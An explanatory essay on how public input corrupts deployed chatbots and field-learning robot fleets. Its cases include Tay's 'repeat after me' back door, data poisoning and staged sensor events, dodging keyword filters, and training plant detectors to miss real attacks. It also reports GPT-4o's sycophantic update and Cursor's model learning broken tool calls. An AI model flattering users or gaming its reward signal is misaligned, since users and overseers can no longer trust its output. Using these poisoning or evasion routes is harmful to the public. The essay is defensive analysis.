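# Chatbots corrupted by public interaction, and what they show about robots and vehicles that learn from field data

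## How a deployed system learns from its users or surroundings

Many AI systems keep changing after release because their makers train new versions on data collected from earlier ones in use. Chatbot companies use conversations and ratings, while companies that run delivery robots or driverless cars use sensor recordings from the street. This data is valuable because developers cannot anticipate everything that people and traffic do, but anyone can supply some of it. The best-known warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post abuse. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count the Tay incident as the first real-world attack on a model's training. They attribute it to Microsoft updating the chatbot in real time from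 what users wrote.

A chatbot corrupted by its users in a day may tell us something about a fleet of robots or cars that learns from field data. That depends on which part of the chatbot the public influenced, and on whether the public can influence the same part of the fleet's system.

### The learning loop

The learning loop is the cycle in which developers record a deployed system's experience, select some of it and assign it labels or rewards. They then train the model on this data, which updates the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), test the updated system and put it back into use.

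*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes one such loop at Meta, for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Suppose a user messages a character and gives the reply a thumbs-up. Meta logs the exchange, but most logged exchanges go no further. Filters drop conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, a sampling step thins out similar messages, and a cap stops any one character from supplying more than 3% of the selection. Annotators may then read a remaining conversation and choose the better of two possible replies.

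Those choices train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score r. Training pushes σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) towards 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula doesn't define a good reply, so anything that tends to separate chosen from rejected replies will raise the score, including length and emojis. Meta therefore filters out pairs that differ too much in either. The chat model then writes several new answers to the user's message, the reward model scores them, and the best one becomes training material if it clears a threshold. After further training and offline tests, a week-long trial typically gives the new version to 10% of traffic. Eight versions went out this way between August 2024 and April 2025.

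A delivery robot might find a van parked across a kerb ramp, stop, and wait for a remote operator to steer it round. Its cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the scene. According to NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, the delivery company Serve logs about a million miles of such data a month, nearly 170 billion samples, and uses it to improve its robots' learning, maps and navigation. Nobody can review that much data by hand, so software has to pick out the events worth keeping.

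Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published the order of the remaining steps for its cars, and data from a delivery robot's trip would plausibly go through much the same ones. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic that flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo then generates a better way of handling the same scene, trains on it, tests the result in a simulator, and releases it only after a safety review. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds automatic labelling, and lists feedback from riders and communities among the things that can flag an event. For the robot at the kerb, the operator's detour could serve as the correction.

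In a robot or vehicle, training updates the policy, the model that turns what the machine senses into actions. In fleet learning, engineers train one shared policy on data from many machines and send the update back to all of them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on fleets of up to 96 robots and describes earlier systems that collected data from both the robots' own runs and the moments when a human stepped in.

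In both loops, the company supplies most of what the model learns to do. The user's message or the blocked ramp provides the situation, while the reply or manoeuvre comes from the response a reward model scores highest, a generated alternative, or an operator at the controls. The model therefore doesn't copy the public by default, but the public's behaviour can still influence it. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could earn no reward, and the chat model's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The increase came from the recorded conversations used as prompts, because a language model tends to continue in the style of earlier turns.

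### Four ways in

A system's output can change without the system having learned anything. Public input can alter behaviour in four ways, which differ in how long the change lasts and who else it affects.

| Route | What the input changes | How long it lasts | Do other users meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Nothing in the model; ordinary code repeats the input or reacts to it | One output | Only if the output is public |
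| Context | The text or sensor data that the model is reading now | Until the conversation or scene ends | Only if they share that context |
| Stored memory | Notes, documents or a map that the system consults later | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry | Yes if the memory is shared, no if it is private |
| Weights | The model itself | Until retraining or a return to an older version | Yes, everyone whom that model serves |

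A chatbot with a repeat-after-me command will post whatever a user types, but it doesn't learn from the text, because repeating it leaves the chatbot unchanged. The post may still be vile and may stay online for years.

Context steering means changing a model's output through the text or memory it reads, without altering its weights. Usually one user steers one conversation. But an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, affects all users at once.

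Of the ways a deployed system can learn, memory is the easiest to mistake for retraining. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that fetch documents from a knowledge base before they answer, so the information they use can change while their weights stay the same. Maps play a similar role in fleets. Sacra's *Fleet-updated urban delivery map*, drawn from an interview with two executives of the delivery company Coco Robotics, describes a map that the robots update in real time with crowded pavements, broken signals and snowbanks. A problem that one robot encounters can change the next robot's route within minutes, without any training. Waymo likewise compares its continuously updated maps to a memory that the car consults alongside its sensors.

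Changes to a model's weights matter most because they can affect its behavior in conversations or on streets unrelated to the original event, and no one can open the model and delete a single entry to undo them. But a weight change need not affect every user. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, kept the base model frozen and trained small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, each for a single simulated user. A corrupted adapter would affect only that user.

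An operator can roughly check where odd behaviour comes from by opening a fresh conversation from an unrelated account. The new conversation won't include the earlier user's context or private memory, and a rule that repeats what users type will echo new text but keeps none of the old. If the behaviour persists, it comes from the standing instructions, a common memory or the weights, which all users share. Removing the instructions and the common memory one at a time, where the operator can, shows which of the three is the source.

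### How fast, and on whose account

In online learning, a developer continually updates a model from new data while people use it. In batch retraining, the developer collects data over a period, trains a new version offline and releases it after tests. The loop delay is the time between an input and the first change it causes in the deployed system's behaviour.

Batch retraining can now be fast, although people tend to associate speed with online learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the result through a set of tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. This is batch retraining by the definition above because testing comes between collecting the data and releasing the model, yet the loop delay is shorter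 than the time Tay was online. Batch retraining differs from online learning in giving a company the chance to stop a bad version before release. Companies vary in how long they have to do this and whether they do it.

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately supplies training data to change what a model learns. The attacker may insert examples, alter them, or alter only their labels. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, stresses that the damage may lie dormant until a trigger appears, such as a word, object or state that sets off the planted behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they describe an opening for it in industrial plants. Operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up as its normal readings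 drift. An attacker who can imitate faulty sensor readings during that period can train the detector to ignore a real attack later.

Coordinated input comes from several people or accounts acting towards a shared aim. It only partly overlaps with poisoning, which requires the input to be used in training. A thousand users who all goad a chatbot into insults may only be steering its context, and they have not poisoned it if the company never trains on those conversations. Poisoning also does not require coordination, since a single contributor poisons the training set if their mislabelled examples get into it.

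### Harm without an attacker

A feedback signal is a rating, correction, acceptance or outcome that determines which behaviour training reinforces. Honest feedback can still reinforce the wrong behaviour, so a feedback loop can go wrong without anyone intending harm.

The clearest public case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out in April 2025. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were users' real opinions, and users sometimes prefer to be agreed with. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

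The update did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the numbers were positive. The company repaired it through two of the four routes. Late on the Sunday after the release, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the older weights, which took around 24 hours.

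Nie and colleagues found a mechanism at Meta that would produce the same drift. Users often give their thumbs-up at the end of a chat, among the thank-yous and compliments, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to score flattery highly. Users also skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the long final answer, which favours long-winded replies. Meta used these signals only to help rank candidate replies and did not train directly on them.

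Kongsilp used a simulation to measure how little misleading feedback it takes to corrupt a model, which is harder to measure in a product. A small language model shopped in a mock online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate judge considered successful. The judge saw only the customer's request and reaction, and the simulated customers were often polite even when the model failed. In three of five runs, the judge mistook one to three warm thank-yous for approval on the first night. Those three models scored between 0 and 3 out of 100 the next day and never recovered, while models trained on the true outcomes reached 62. In a second test, the customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. An improved judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

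The second result seems to me more worrying for vehicles, because interpreting the feedback better cannot fix it. A passenger may give a ride five stars without having seen the car pass too close to a cyclist on the other side.

Sometimes the fault lies in how developers filter the training data. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model had called a tool incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues report that the model was therefore never penalized for a broken call, and it learned, through no fault of its users, to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

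### Three reasons fleets might be safer

The case for treating robots and cars differently from Tay rests on three claims, all plausible and none of them self-evident.

One claim is that fleets retrain slowly. If weeks of testing come between a strange event and the release of a policy trained on it, engineers have time to notice a problem, and Waymo does require a safety review before release. But testing protects people only if it looks for the fault in question, and OpenAI's did not. The claim also applies only to a model's weights, since a map shared by the whole fleet can change in minutes.

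Typing abuse at a chatbot is free, and one person can do it from a thousand accounts. Staging, which means arranging real events so that a robot's or vehicle's sensors record misleading experience, requires objects and people at a particular place. Whether that requirement is enough to deter attackers depends on how many staged events it takes to change a learned policy. A training loop that searches for unusual events may well pick up a staged one sooner than an ordinary trip.

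The last claim is about curation, which means choosing, checking, labelling and weighting data before training. A fleet operator owns the sensors and decides what counts as a good example, whereas Tay's users wrote straight into the conversation. But Meta also curates its chat data heavily, so curation is not unique to fleets. Curation protects a system to the extent that the people and software doing it can tell misleading records from rare but valid ones, which a fleet most needs to learn from.

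## What happened to Tay, and how much of it was learning

All three claims rest on the assumption that learning corrupted Tay. The abuse is well documented, but there is much less evidence of learning, and most of the posts that made Tay notorious have a simpler explanation.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company's research and search divisions had built it to talk like a 19-year-old American woman, for an audience of 18- to 24-year-olds. They said its purpose was to research how people converse.

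Tay had some protection from the start. According to Microsoft's account, which Hobson summarised on his blog, Tay drew mainly on public data that the team had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, along with material written by staff who included improvisational comedians. *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a BuzzFeed News article, cites sources at Microsoft who said Tay also had some filters for vulgarity. Tay gave prepared answers on a few subjects. It replied blandly to questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, and it gave several people who brought up Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games, almost the same sentence condemning it.

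At about 11 a.m. on launch day, someone started the first thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Its users spent the next several hours goading the chatbot. Russell Thomas, then a PhD candidate in computational social science at George Mason University, read these threads a few days later. He saw no sign that the users understood how Tay worked or that their goading had corrupted it. At about 4.50 p.m. on launch day, a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay obeyed the command "repeat after me" by posting whatever the user typed next. Five minutes later the method was on 4chan, with proof that it worked.

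Tay signed off about 16 hours after its first message, with a tweet about needing sleep. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that it sent over 96,000 tweets, while Neff and Nagy (2016) count more than 93,000. The higher figure averages about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out.

Microsoft apologised on 25 March and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Tay came back by accident during testing. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck, tweeting several times a second that someone was too fast and should take a rest. These tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The repeated message looks like a prepared reply to people who send messages too quickly, and Tay may well have been sending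 it to itself. Microsoft took the account offline again and made it private.

Tay's successor, Zo, came out in December 2016. According to *Chinski czatbot Microsoftu unika niewygodnych tematow*, an article on the Polish technology site CentrumXP, Zo would not talk about Hitler, although Tay had. Blocking a subject is a sensible precaution whether a chatbot picked up its opinions from users, from its original data or from a rule, so the change doesn't show what Microsoft thought had gone wrong in Tay.

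### A coordinated attack on what?

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. Its first statement, on 24 March, acknowledged that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Ingram, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, Fortune, 2016). The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). In Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people who had exploited a vulnerability. He said the company had prepared for many other attacks but admitted a critical oversight for this one. He didn't identify the vulnerability, as The Hacker News pointed out in *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

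The single specific vulnerability Lee described could be a command that makes a chatbot post anything, or a flaw in how Tay learned. People have read the wording both ways ever since.

According to BuzzFeed News, Tay learned hate speech until it produced such language unaided, and trolls taught it through the game "repeat after me." But most of the article's examples show only the game. In one, a user tries to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, which replies that it doesn't comment on such issues. The user then switches to "repeat after me" and gets the remark. The command bypassed the prepared evasion that had worked against persuasion, so Tay didn't have to change between the two attempts.

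Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, argued that the "repeat after me" command accounted for nearly all of Tay's offensive tweets. His *Repeat After Me* (2016) describes the command as a back door that the developers had left open. A user gave the command, Tay replied that it would do its best, the user typed something vile and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that the remark looked like Tay's own. Ottenheimer asked readers to demand the full thread behind every offensive tweet. He wrote that he had gone through tens of thousands and that the cause was almost always dictation.

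That is the most direct evidence anyone has offered about the tweets as a whole, but Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he himself called non-random. Microsoft later deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, by The Hacker News's count, so repeating his check would be difficult. He also said the technology site The Verge had reached the same conclusion, but The Verge had found that "many" of the nastiest posts were copies and that some of the weirder ones came out unprompted.

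Thomas eventually reached much the same view as Ottenheimer. He first wrote that dictated text had entered Tay's language system, that Tay could then reuse the words in later conversations, and that the trolls reinforced them by talking to it. That would have made the command a means of data poisoning. He withdrew this claim the same day. After some searching, he had found no case of Tay reusing the dictated text later, and he now thought Tay had only ever repeated it on command.

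His next post, Thomas's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), traced the command to ALICE, a free chatbot that picks its replies from hand-written rules, or to something similar. Many hobbyists have built their own versions of ALICE, and Thomas found rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a public copy. He inferred that Microsoft had used such a system and failed to remove an old rule. The match is weaker than his title suggests, because Tay echoed users who said "repeat after me" and the versions of ALICE he looked at did not. In the public copy, that phrase produces a complaint about word games, although "repeat this" does produce an echo. The online version he tried answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Someone could have edited the rule, and a leftover feature remains a plausible explanation, but no public evidence links Tay to ALICE's rules.

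### What Microsoft meant by learning

Microsoft's repeated statements are the strongest evidence that Tay learned anything. Kati London, one of its researchers, told BuzzFeed News before the launch that the more people talked to Tay, the smarter it would get. Writers have often quoted that line since, usually without its second half. Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, includes more of the quotation, which shows that London was talking about how Tay could speak "to you" in a more appropriate way. Microsoft likewise promised on Tay's website, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you".

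Taken literally, this means Tay would keep a separate memory for each user, which would have kept one person's abuse from affecting anyone else. In a news report that Ottenheimer quotes, a spokeswoman described another kind of learning, in which Microsoft would use whatever Tay learned to inform future products. The company would do this learning later and offline. In the usual story, the deployed chatbot updated a shared model within hours. Neither description requires this, but neither rules it out, since Microsoft may have been describing a live learning system loosely for a general audience.

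### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay made some of its offensive replies without a preceding command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas checked a saved copy of the thread and accepted that the user had not dictated the reply. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. MIT Technology Review reports that Tay sent the magazine's writer and another person the same abusive sentence about the singer Taylor Swift.

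These replies show that not every bad post was an echo. Whether they show learning depends on where the words came from, and the original training data is an obvious possible source. In *TayAndYou*, the software developer Stephen Merity (Smerity) argued that Tay was toxic before its public release. One of its admired witty replies duplicated, word for word, a response someone had posted a month earlier. He judged that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, were near-exact repeats of old text, and thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning at all. Microsoft did describe its data as cleaned and filtered, but a filter that looks for slurs would pass "it was made up", which is harmless on its own but offensive as an answer to a question about the Holocaust.

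Merity's argument also has a weakness, because he shows a match for only one reply, a witty one. He leaves readers to assume that a similar search would work for the Gervais and Holocaust answers. The witty reply can't have come from Tay's users, since the text it copies appeared a month before the launch. Without such a match, an offensive answer could have come from old data or from something a user typed after the launch.

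Thomas instead thought the software had composed the Gervais answer itself. The parts of the sentence (atheism, Hitler, totalitarianism) fit together mechanically, and he suggested that a question about Christianity might have produced the same sentence with Jesus in it. That would also require no learning on the day, because training data with enough internet argument in it will contain many sentences that mention both Hitler and atheism.

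Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made a scheduling assistant, proposed a third source. In a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, he guessed from Microsoft's earlier work that Tay drew on a body of text to which the system kept adding new data, including users' exact conversations. On this view, Tay would look up old replies and send them again, some of them only a few hours old. This would explain why two people got an identical sentence, but so would a fixed stock of text from before the launch. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, also called it a search engine with no AI in it. Nobody can check that claim, but it is consistent with Mortensen's guess.

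### Sorting the posts by route

4chan's campaign was clearly coordinated input. Whether it was also data poisoning depends on which of the four routes it took, and each would have left different traces in Microsoft's records.

| Route | Evidence in Tay's case | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Dictated posts, many with the command visible in the thread | The message before each post, and the rule that fired |
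| Context | The Gervais answer followed a long conversation | The same question, put to a saved copy of Tay with no earlier conversation |
| Stored memory | Two people got an identical reply; Mortensen's guess | Every stored reply, with its origin and the time it entered |
| Weights | Microsoft's general statements that Tay learned | Copies of the model from the start and the end of the day |

The fixed rule accounts for most of the worst posts that anyone has traced. Users could exploit at least one other feature of the same kind, which circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. BuzzFeed News shows users sending Tay a picture of Hitler. Merity notes that the feature chose from a small number of captions, so a user only had to pick the face.

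To determine whether Tay learned its offensive answers from users, Microsoft would need to put the same questions to the launch version and the final version, then trace any new answer back to a user's message. Opening a fresh conversation from an unrelated account at the end of the day would not have been enough, because an offensive answer to a stranger could have come from data that was in place before the launch.

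The timing of events that afternoon is a rough substitute for that comparison. 4chan's users insulted Tay for nearly six hours without much effect, and the flood of quotable abuse began after the command became known. If Tay had been learning continually from what people wrote to it, it would probably have worsened gradually before 4.50 p.m. The timing is only weak evidence against the learning account, because Tay might have been updated in batches, and the amount of abuse rose sharply once the trick had spread.

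Chatbots that learn directly from strangers can go bad, and their logs can show when this has happened. A hobbyist on the forum Hacker News said his own bot turned casually racist within a day or two of going live. He read the logs and traced its hatred of Asians to one particularly vitriolic person. None of the accounts of Tay includes similar evidence linking a reply that users hadn't dictated to something a user had said earlier.

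The public evidence suggests that users dictated most of the notorious posts, and the rest could have come from text that predated the launch. Tay may also have learned some things live through a shared store of replies. The least supported explanation is that its weights changed during those 16 hours.

### XiaoIce learned from its users and stayed online

Microsoft had a reason to expect better from Tay. By the time of the apology for Tay, Microsoft's Chinese-language chatbot, XiaoIce, had been running for almost two years, since May 2014, apparently without a major incident. Lee wrote in the apology that some 40 million people used XiaoIce. Reporters understood Tay to be similar to XiaoIce or based on it.

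There is far better evidence that XiaoIce learned from the public than that Tay did. In a 2015 Nautilus article, *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot*, Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group behind XiaoIce, wrote that 26% of the data in its core chat software came from its own conversations with people. He called this a self-learning loop. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes how the loop worked a few years later, when its store of data had grown to more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies.

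The software first labelled each pair with details such as the topic, the user's mood and the tone of the reply. It then kept only pairs whose reply suited XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate 18-year-old, and threw out those with personal information, inappropriate content or garbled text. When a new message arrived, a search brought back up to 400 candidate replies from the store and a ranking model chose among them. If there was no valid candidate, XiaoIce sent a reply that an editor had written. By 2018, 70% of its responses came from its own past conversations. (That figure counts replies sent, while Wang's counts data held, so the two don't measure growth in the same thing.)

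This is learning through stored memory. Microsoft also trained a neural network on the same store to write replies on subjects that the search covered badly, so users also influenced the model's weights. But Microsoft added the network only in the fifth generation of XiaoIce, in August 2017. If Microsoft based Tay on the XiaoIce of early 2016, Tay probably looked up most of its replies, as Mortensen guessed, and any live learning would have happened in the store.

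The most popular explanation at the time for why Tay turned nasty and XiaoIce didn't was Chinese censorship. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that censors remove offending messages before a chatbot can learn from them, and that users hold back for fear of losing their accounts. This may well explain why nobody taught XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it does less to explain why XiaoIce didn't pick up ordinary abuse. A Chinese journalist who interviewed XiaoIce in July 2014 asked it why it didn't get angry when so many people insulted it. Microsoft had also released a similar chatbot in Japan, which China's censors don't control, and BuzzFeed News reported no comparable trouble there.

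Some of the censorship was built into XiaoIce itself. In November 2016 a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the company filtered "a range of topics" for XiaoIce, but did not list them (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). Reporters had found that it dodged questions about Tiananmen and Donald Trump. When one message mentioned toppling the Communist Party, XiaoIce replied that it would be stupid to answer, because the user would take a screenshot. In 2017, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, it answered a question about whether it was patriotic with a string of symbols. These filters would have blocked some of what happened to Tay. However, Microsoft confirmed them eight months after it withdrew Tay, and they may not have been as broad in March 2016.

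A second difference is the audience. Tay mostly answered in public, where a single outrageous reply could reach thousands of people and earn the person who provoked it some credit on 4chan. Wang wrote that most conversations with XiaoIce were about private matters, which gives trolls less to gain. But XiaoIce was also active on Weibo, a public network similar to Twitter, and six million people had posted their conversations with it, so there were many chances for others to see bad replies. XiaoIce also drew a sudden crowd, receiving 1.5 million invitations to group chats in its first 72 hours.

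A more specific answer is that XiaoIce's developers treated echoing as a fault. If a candidate reply only repeated what the user had just said, the software treated the conversation as failing and might change the subject. When it drew replies from news and lectures, it widened the search to avoid repeating the user's words. Tay, by contrast, had a command that made it repeat what users said. The paper describes XiaoIce in 2018, so some of these features may be newer than Tay, and may even be a response to it.

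No one can cleanly separate these explanations, because the two chatbots differed in language, country, platform and age, and 4chan users never targeted XiaoIce. The comparison still counts against the popular lesson that learning from the public corrupts a chatbot. XiaoIce took in filtered user conversations for years without a collapse like Tay's, and Tay's worst posts did not depend on learning.

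### How the learning account became a textbook fact

The claim that Tay learned to be offensive began in journalism and was soon treated as fact. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, wrote that Tay at first repeated what trolls said and soon "learned" to offend without being goaded. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), a course essay, describes Tay as using people's responses to refine its conversational model. *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a chapter in an eCampusOntario online textbook, gives Tay as an example of data poisoning and says malicious users manipulated its learning process within 24 hours.

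Security catalogues gave the story more authority. *Case Studies Page*, an early version of a now widely used list of attacks on AI systems, files the incident under "Tay Poisoning" and states that users poisoned the training data. It cites two sources, Microsoft's apology and an article in IEEE Spectrum. Tay's is the only case on the page that doesn't name the people or company that reported it. The apology can't support the claim by itself, since Lee never identified the vulnerability.

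The current entry, in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), adds that adversaries used the "repeat after me" function to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language, which Tay then repeated, unprompted, to innocent users. This combines the two rival accounts by saying that Tay learned from what users dictated. Thomas made nearly the same claim in March 2016 but withdrew it within the day, when he could find no dictated text reappearing later. The US government taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also treats the incident as an attack on Tay's training.

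MITRE may have unpublished evidence, and its entry may be right. The two accounts require different repairs, though. Microsoft needed to control what went into the dataset if users poisoned Tay's data. But if users dictated Tay's posts, Microsoft needed to remove the command that let them do this, because controlling the data would not have stopped Tay from posting what the next person typed.

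## Later chatbots that changed under public pressure

Tay is weak evidence that strangers can teach a chatbot to be offensive, because users seem to have dictated most of its worst posts. Some other chatbots are better evidence because their developers or a regulator later explained how they worked. Several produced the same kind of abuse as Tay through different mechanisms, and in one case the public probably had no lasting effect on the chatbot.

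### A game that reused its players' lines

The clearest example of a bot picking up abuse from the public comes from Bot or Not?, an online game that Anthony Garvan made in 2014, two years before Tay. The game paired each player at random with a partner and asked whether the partner was a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations. Garvan told the story only after Tay's launch, in a post summarised in a Washington Post article that NDTV republished.

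The game went viral on Reddit. After the excitement died down, Garvan typed "Hi!" to the bot, and it answered with a racial slur. He read comments about the game and found that some players had worked out that the bot would eventually reuse their phrases. A handful of people had then spammed it with racist messages.

Garvan had in effect opened a fresh conversation from an unrelated account. His greeting gave the bot nothing to repeat and no hostile context to continue, so the slur almost certainly came from something the bot had stored. He learned from the players' comments how it got there.

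The corruption probably came through stored memory, a pool of old lines used for every player, although the article doesn't describe the software. Garvan's repair is consistent with this. He removed the slurs, which is easier in a list of sentences than in a model's weights, and changed the game so that it mildly trolled anyone who tried to put them back. The fix worked at least partly, but deleting slurs doesn't remove hateful sentences made of ordinary words.

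The spammers may have coordinated, or each may have read the same comments. There were few of them, and most of the players who came from Reddit presumably typed nothing racist. But a bot that draws on everything typed to it will be influenced most by the people who type the most.

A year later Coca-Cola was similarly embarrassed by its #MakeItHappy campaign, which automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text and posted them from the company's account. Someone at Gawker, a news and gossip site, realised that the software would even turn a white nationalist slogan into a picture of a balloon dog. Gawker then set up a bot that fed the campaign passages from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola republished several of them before it ended the campaign. The software did not learn from the tweets. It followed a fixed rule, like Tay's "repeat after me" command, and switching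 it off fixed the problem completely.

### Lee Luda's replies came from other people's messages

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it in less than a month. Users on several forums shared tips for turning it into a "sex slave". Others encouraged it to make discriminatory remarks, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*. When a user brought up lesbians, Luda replied that it really hated them and they looked disgusting. Scatter Lab suspended the service after about 20 days.

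Many people took this for a second Tay. A report from The Diplomat in the AI Incident Database describes users "training" Luda to produce hate speech through a feature that personalised it. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied this. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) quotes him as saying that Luda did not immediately apply users' conversations to its learning system. Scatter Lab did plan to train on the hostile conversations, with signals to mark what was acceptable, and to apply the first results by the end of March 2021. Luda was offline by mid-January, so if Kim was right, the company withdrew it before any user's conversation had changed the model.

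Kim had an interest in saying so, but the country's privacy regulator described the system in a way that supports his claim. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises the regulator's findings. Scatter Lab had collected messages from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, through two of its own apps, one of which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to train Luda's model. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database of responses, and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them.

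On this description, the remark about lesbians was probably something a young woman had once typed to someone she knew, and she may not have been writing about lesbians. Scatter Lab told Koo that the database held separate, independent sentences (*AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). A message calling something disgusting could therefore have been about insects, and it would become hate speech only when the software picked it as the answer to a question about a minority. Users could choose the question but could not put the answer in the database.

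Some users got controversial or private material from Luda without trying to. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, studied 639 screenshots of chats with Luda that people posted on a Korean forum from 1 to 8 January 2021, before large numbers of trolls arrived there. About 49% of the posts showed no attempt to test the chatbot. About 23% of the conversations were hostile, a category that covered hate speech, controversial issues and sexual harassment, while 42% were friendly or romantic. In some chats Luda brought up controversial material first, and users who had not been testing it posted the result in astonishment. Other users asked an everyday question, such as where to have a chicken dinner delivered, and Luda replied with someone's private information.

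We can't infer from these shares how all 750,000 users behaved, because people choose which screenshots to post. Still, the unprovoked replies are hard to blame on trolls. The leaked details also point to the old messages as the source, since the regulator found that Scatter Lab had not tried to remove names, phone numbers or addresses before training.

Users did steer Luda within conversations. The company had blocked certain keywords, but some users got sexual replies by avoiding explicit words. Because they shared their methods, the input was loosely coordinated. These methods worked through the conversation's context, so their effect would have ended with each chat.

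Luda's problems were already in the version Scatter Lab launched, rather than caused by its users, so going back to that version would not have fixed them. On 15 January the company announced that it would discard the whole database and the conversation model once the official investigations were over, mainly because of privacy. The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April 2021, chiefly for using people's messages without proper consent. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded damages of up to 400,000 won per person, a ruling that Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists as under appeal. Luda returned in October 2022, after what The Asia Business Daily called better training.

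### Grok and the instruction to match the thread

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" for hours.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the company updated code that runs before a post reaches the language model, which unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The update took place at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI disabled the chatbot at 3.13 p.m. the next day (xAI, 2025), so the instructions were live for about 16 hours, as long as Tay's first run.

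xAI staff noticed the posts that morning and removed parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones mattered. They blamed three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok follow whatever leaning a thread already had, including hate speech. Grok's replies also appear in the thread, so one bad reply would presumably have made the next more likely.

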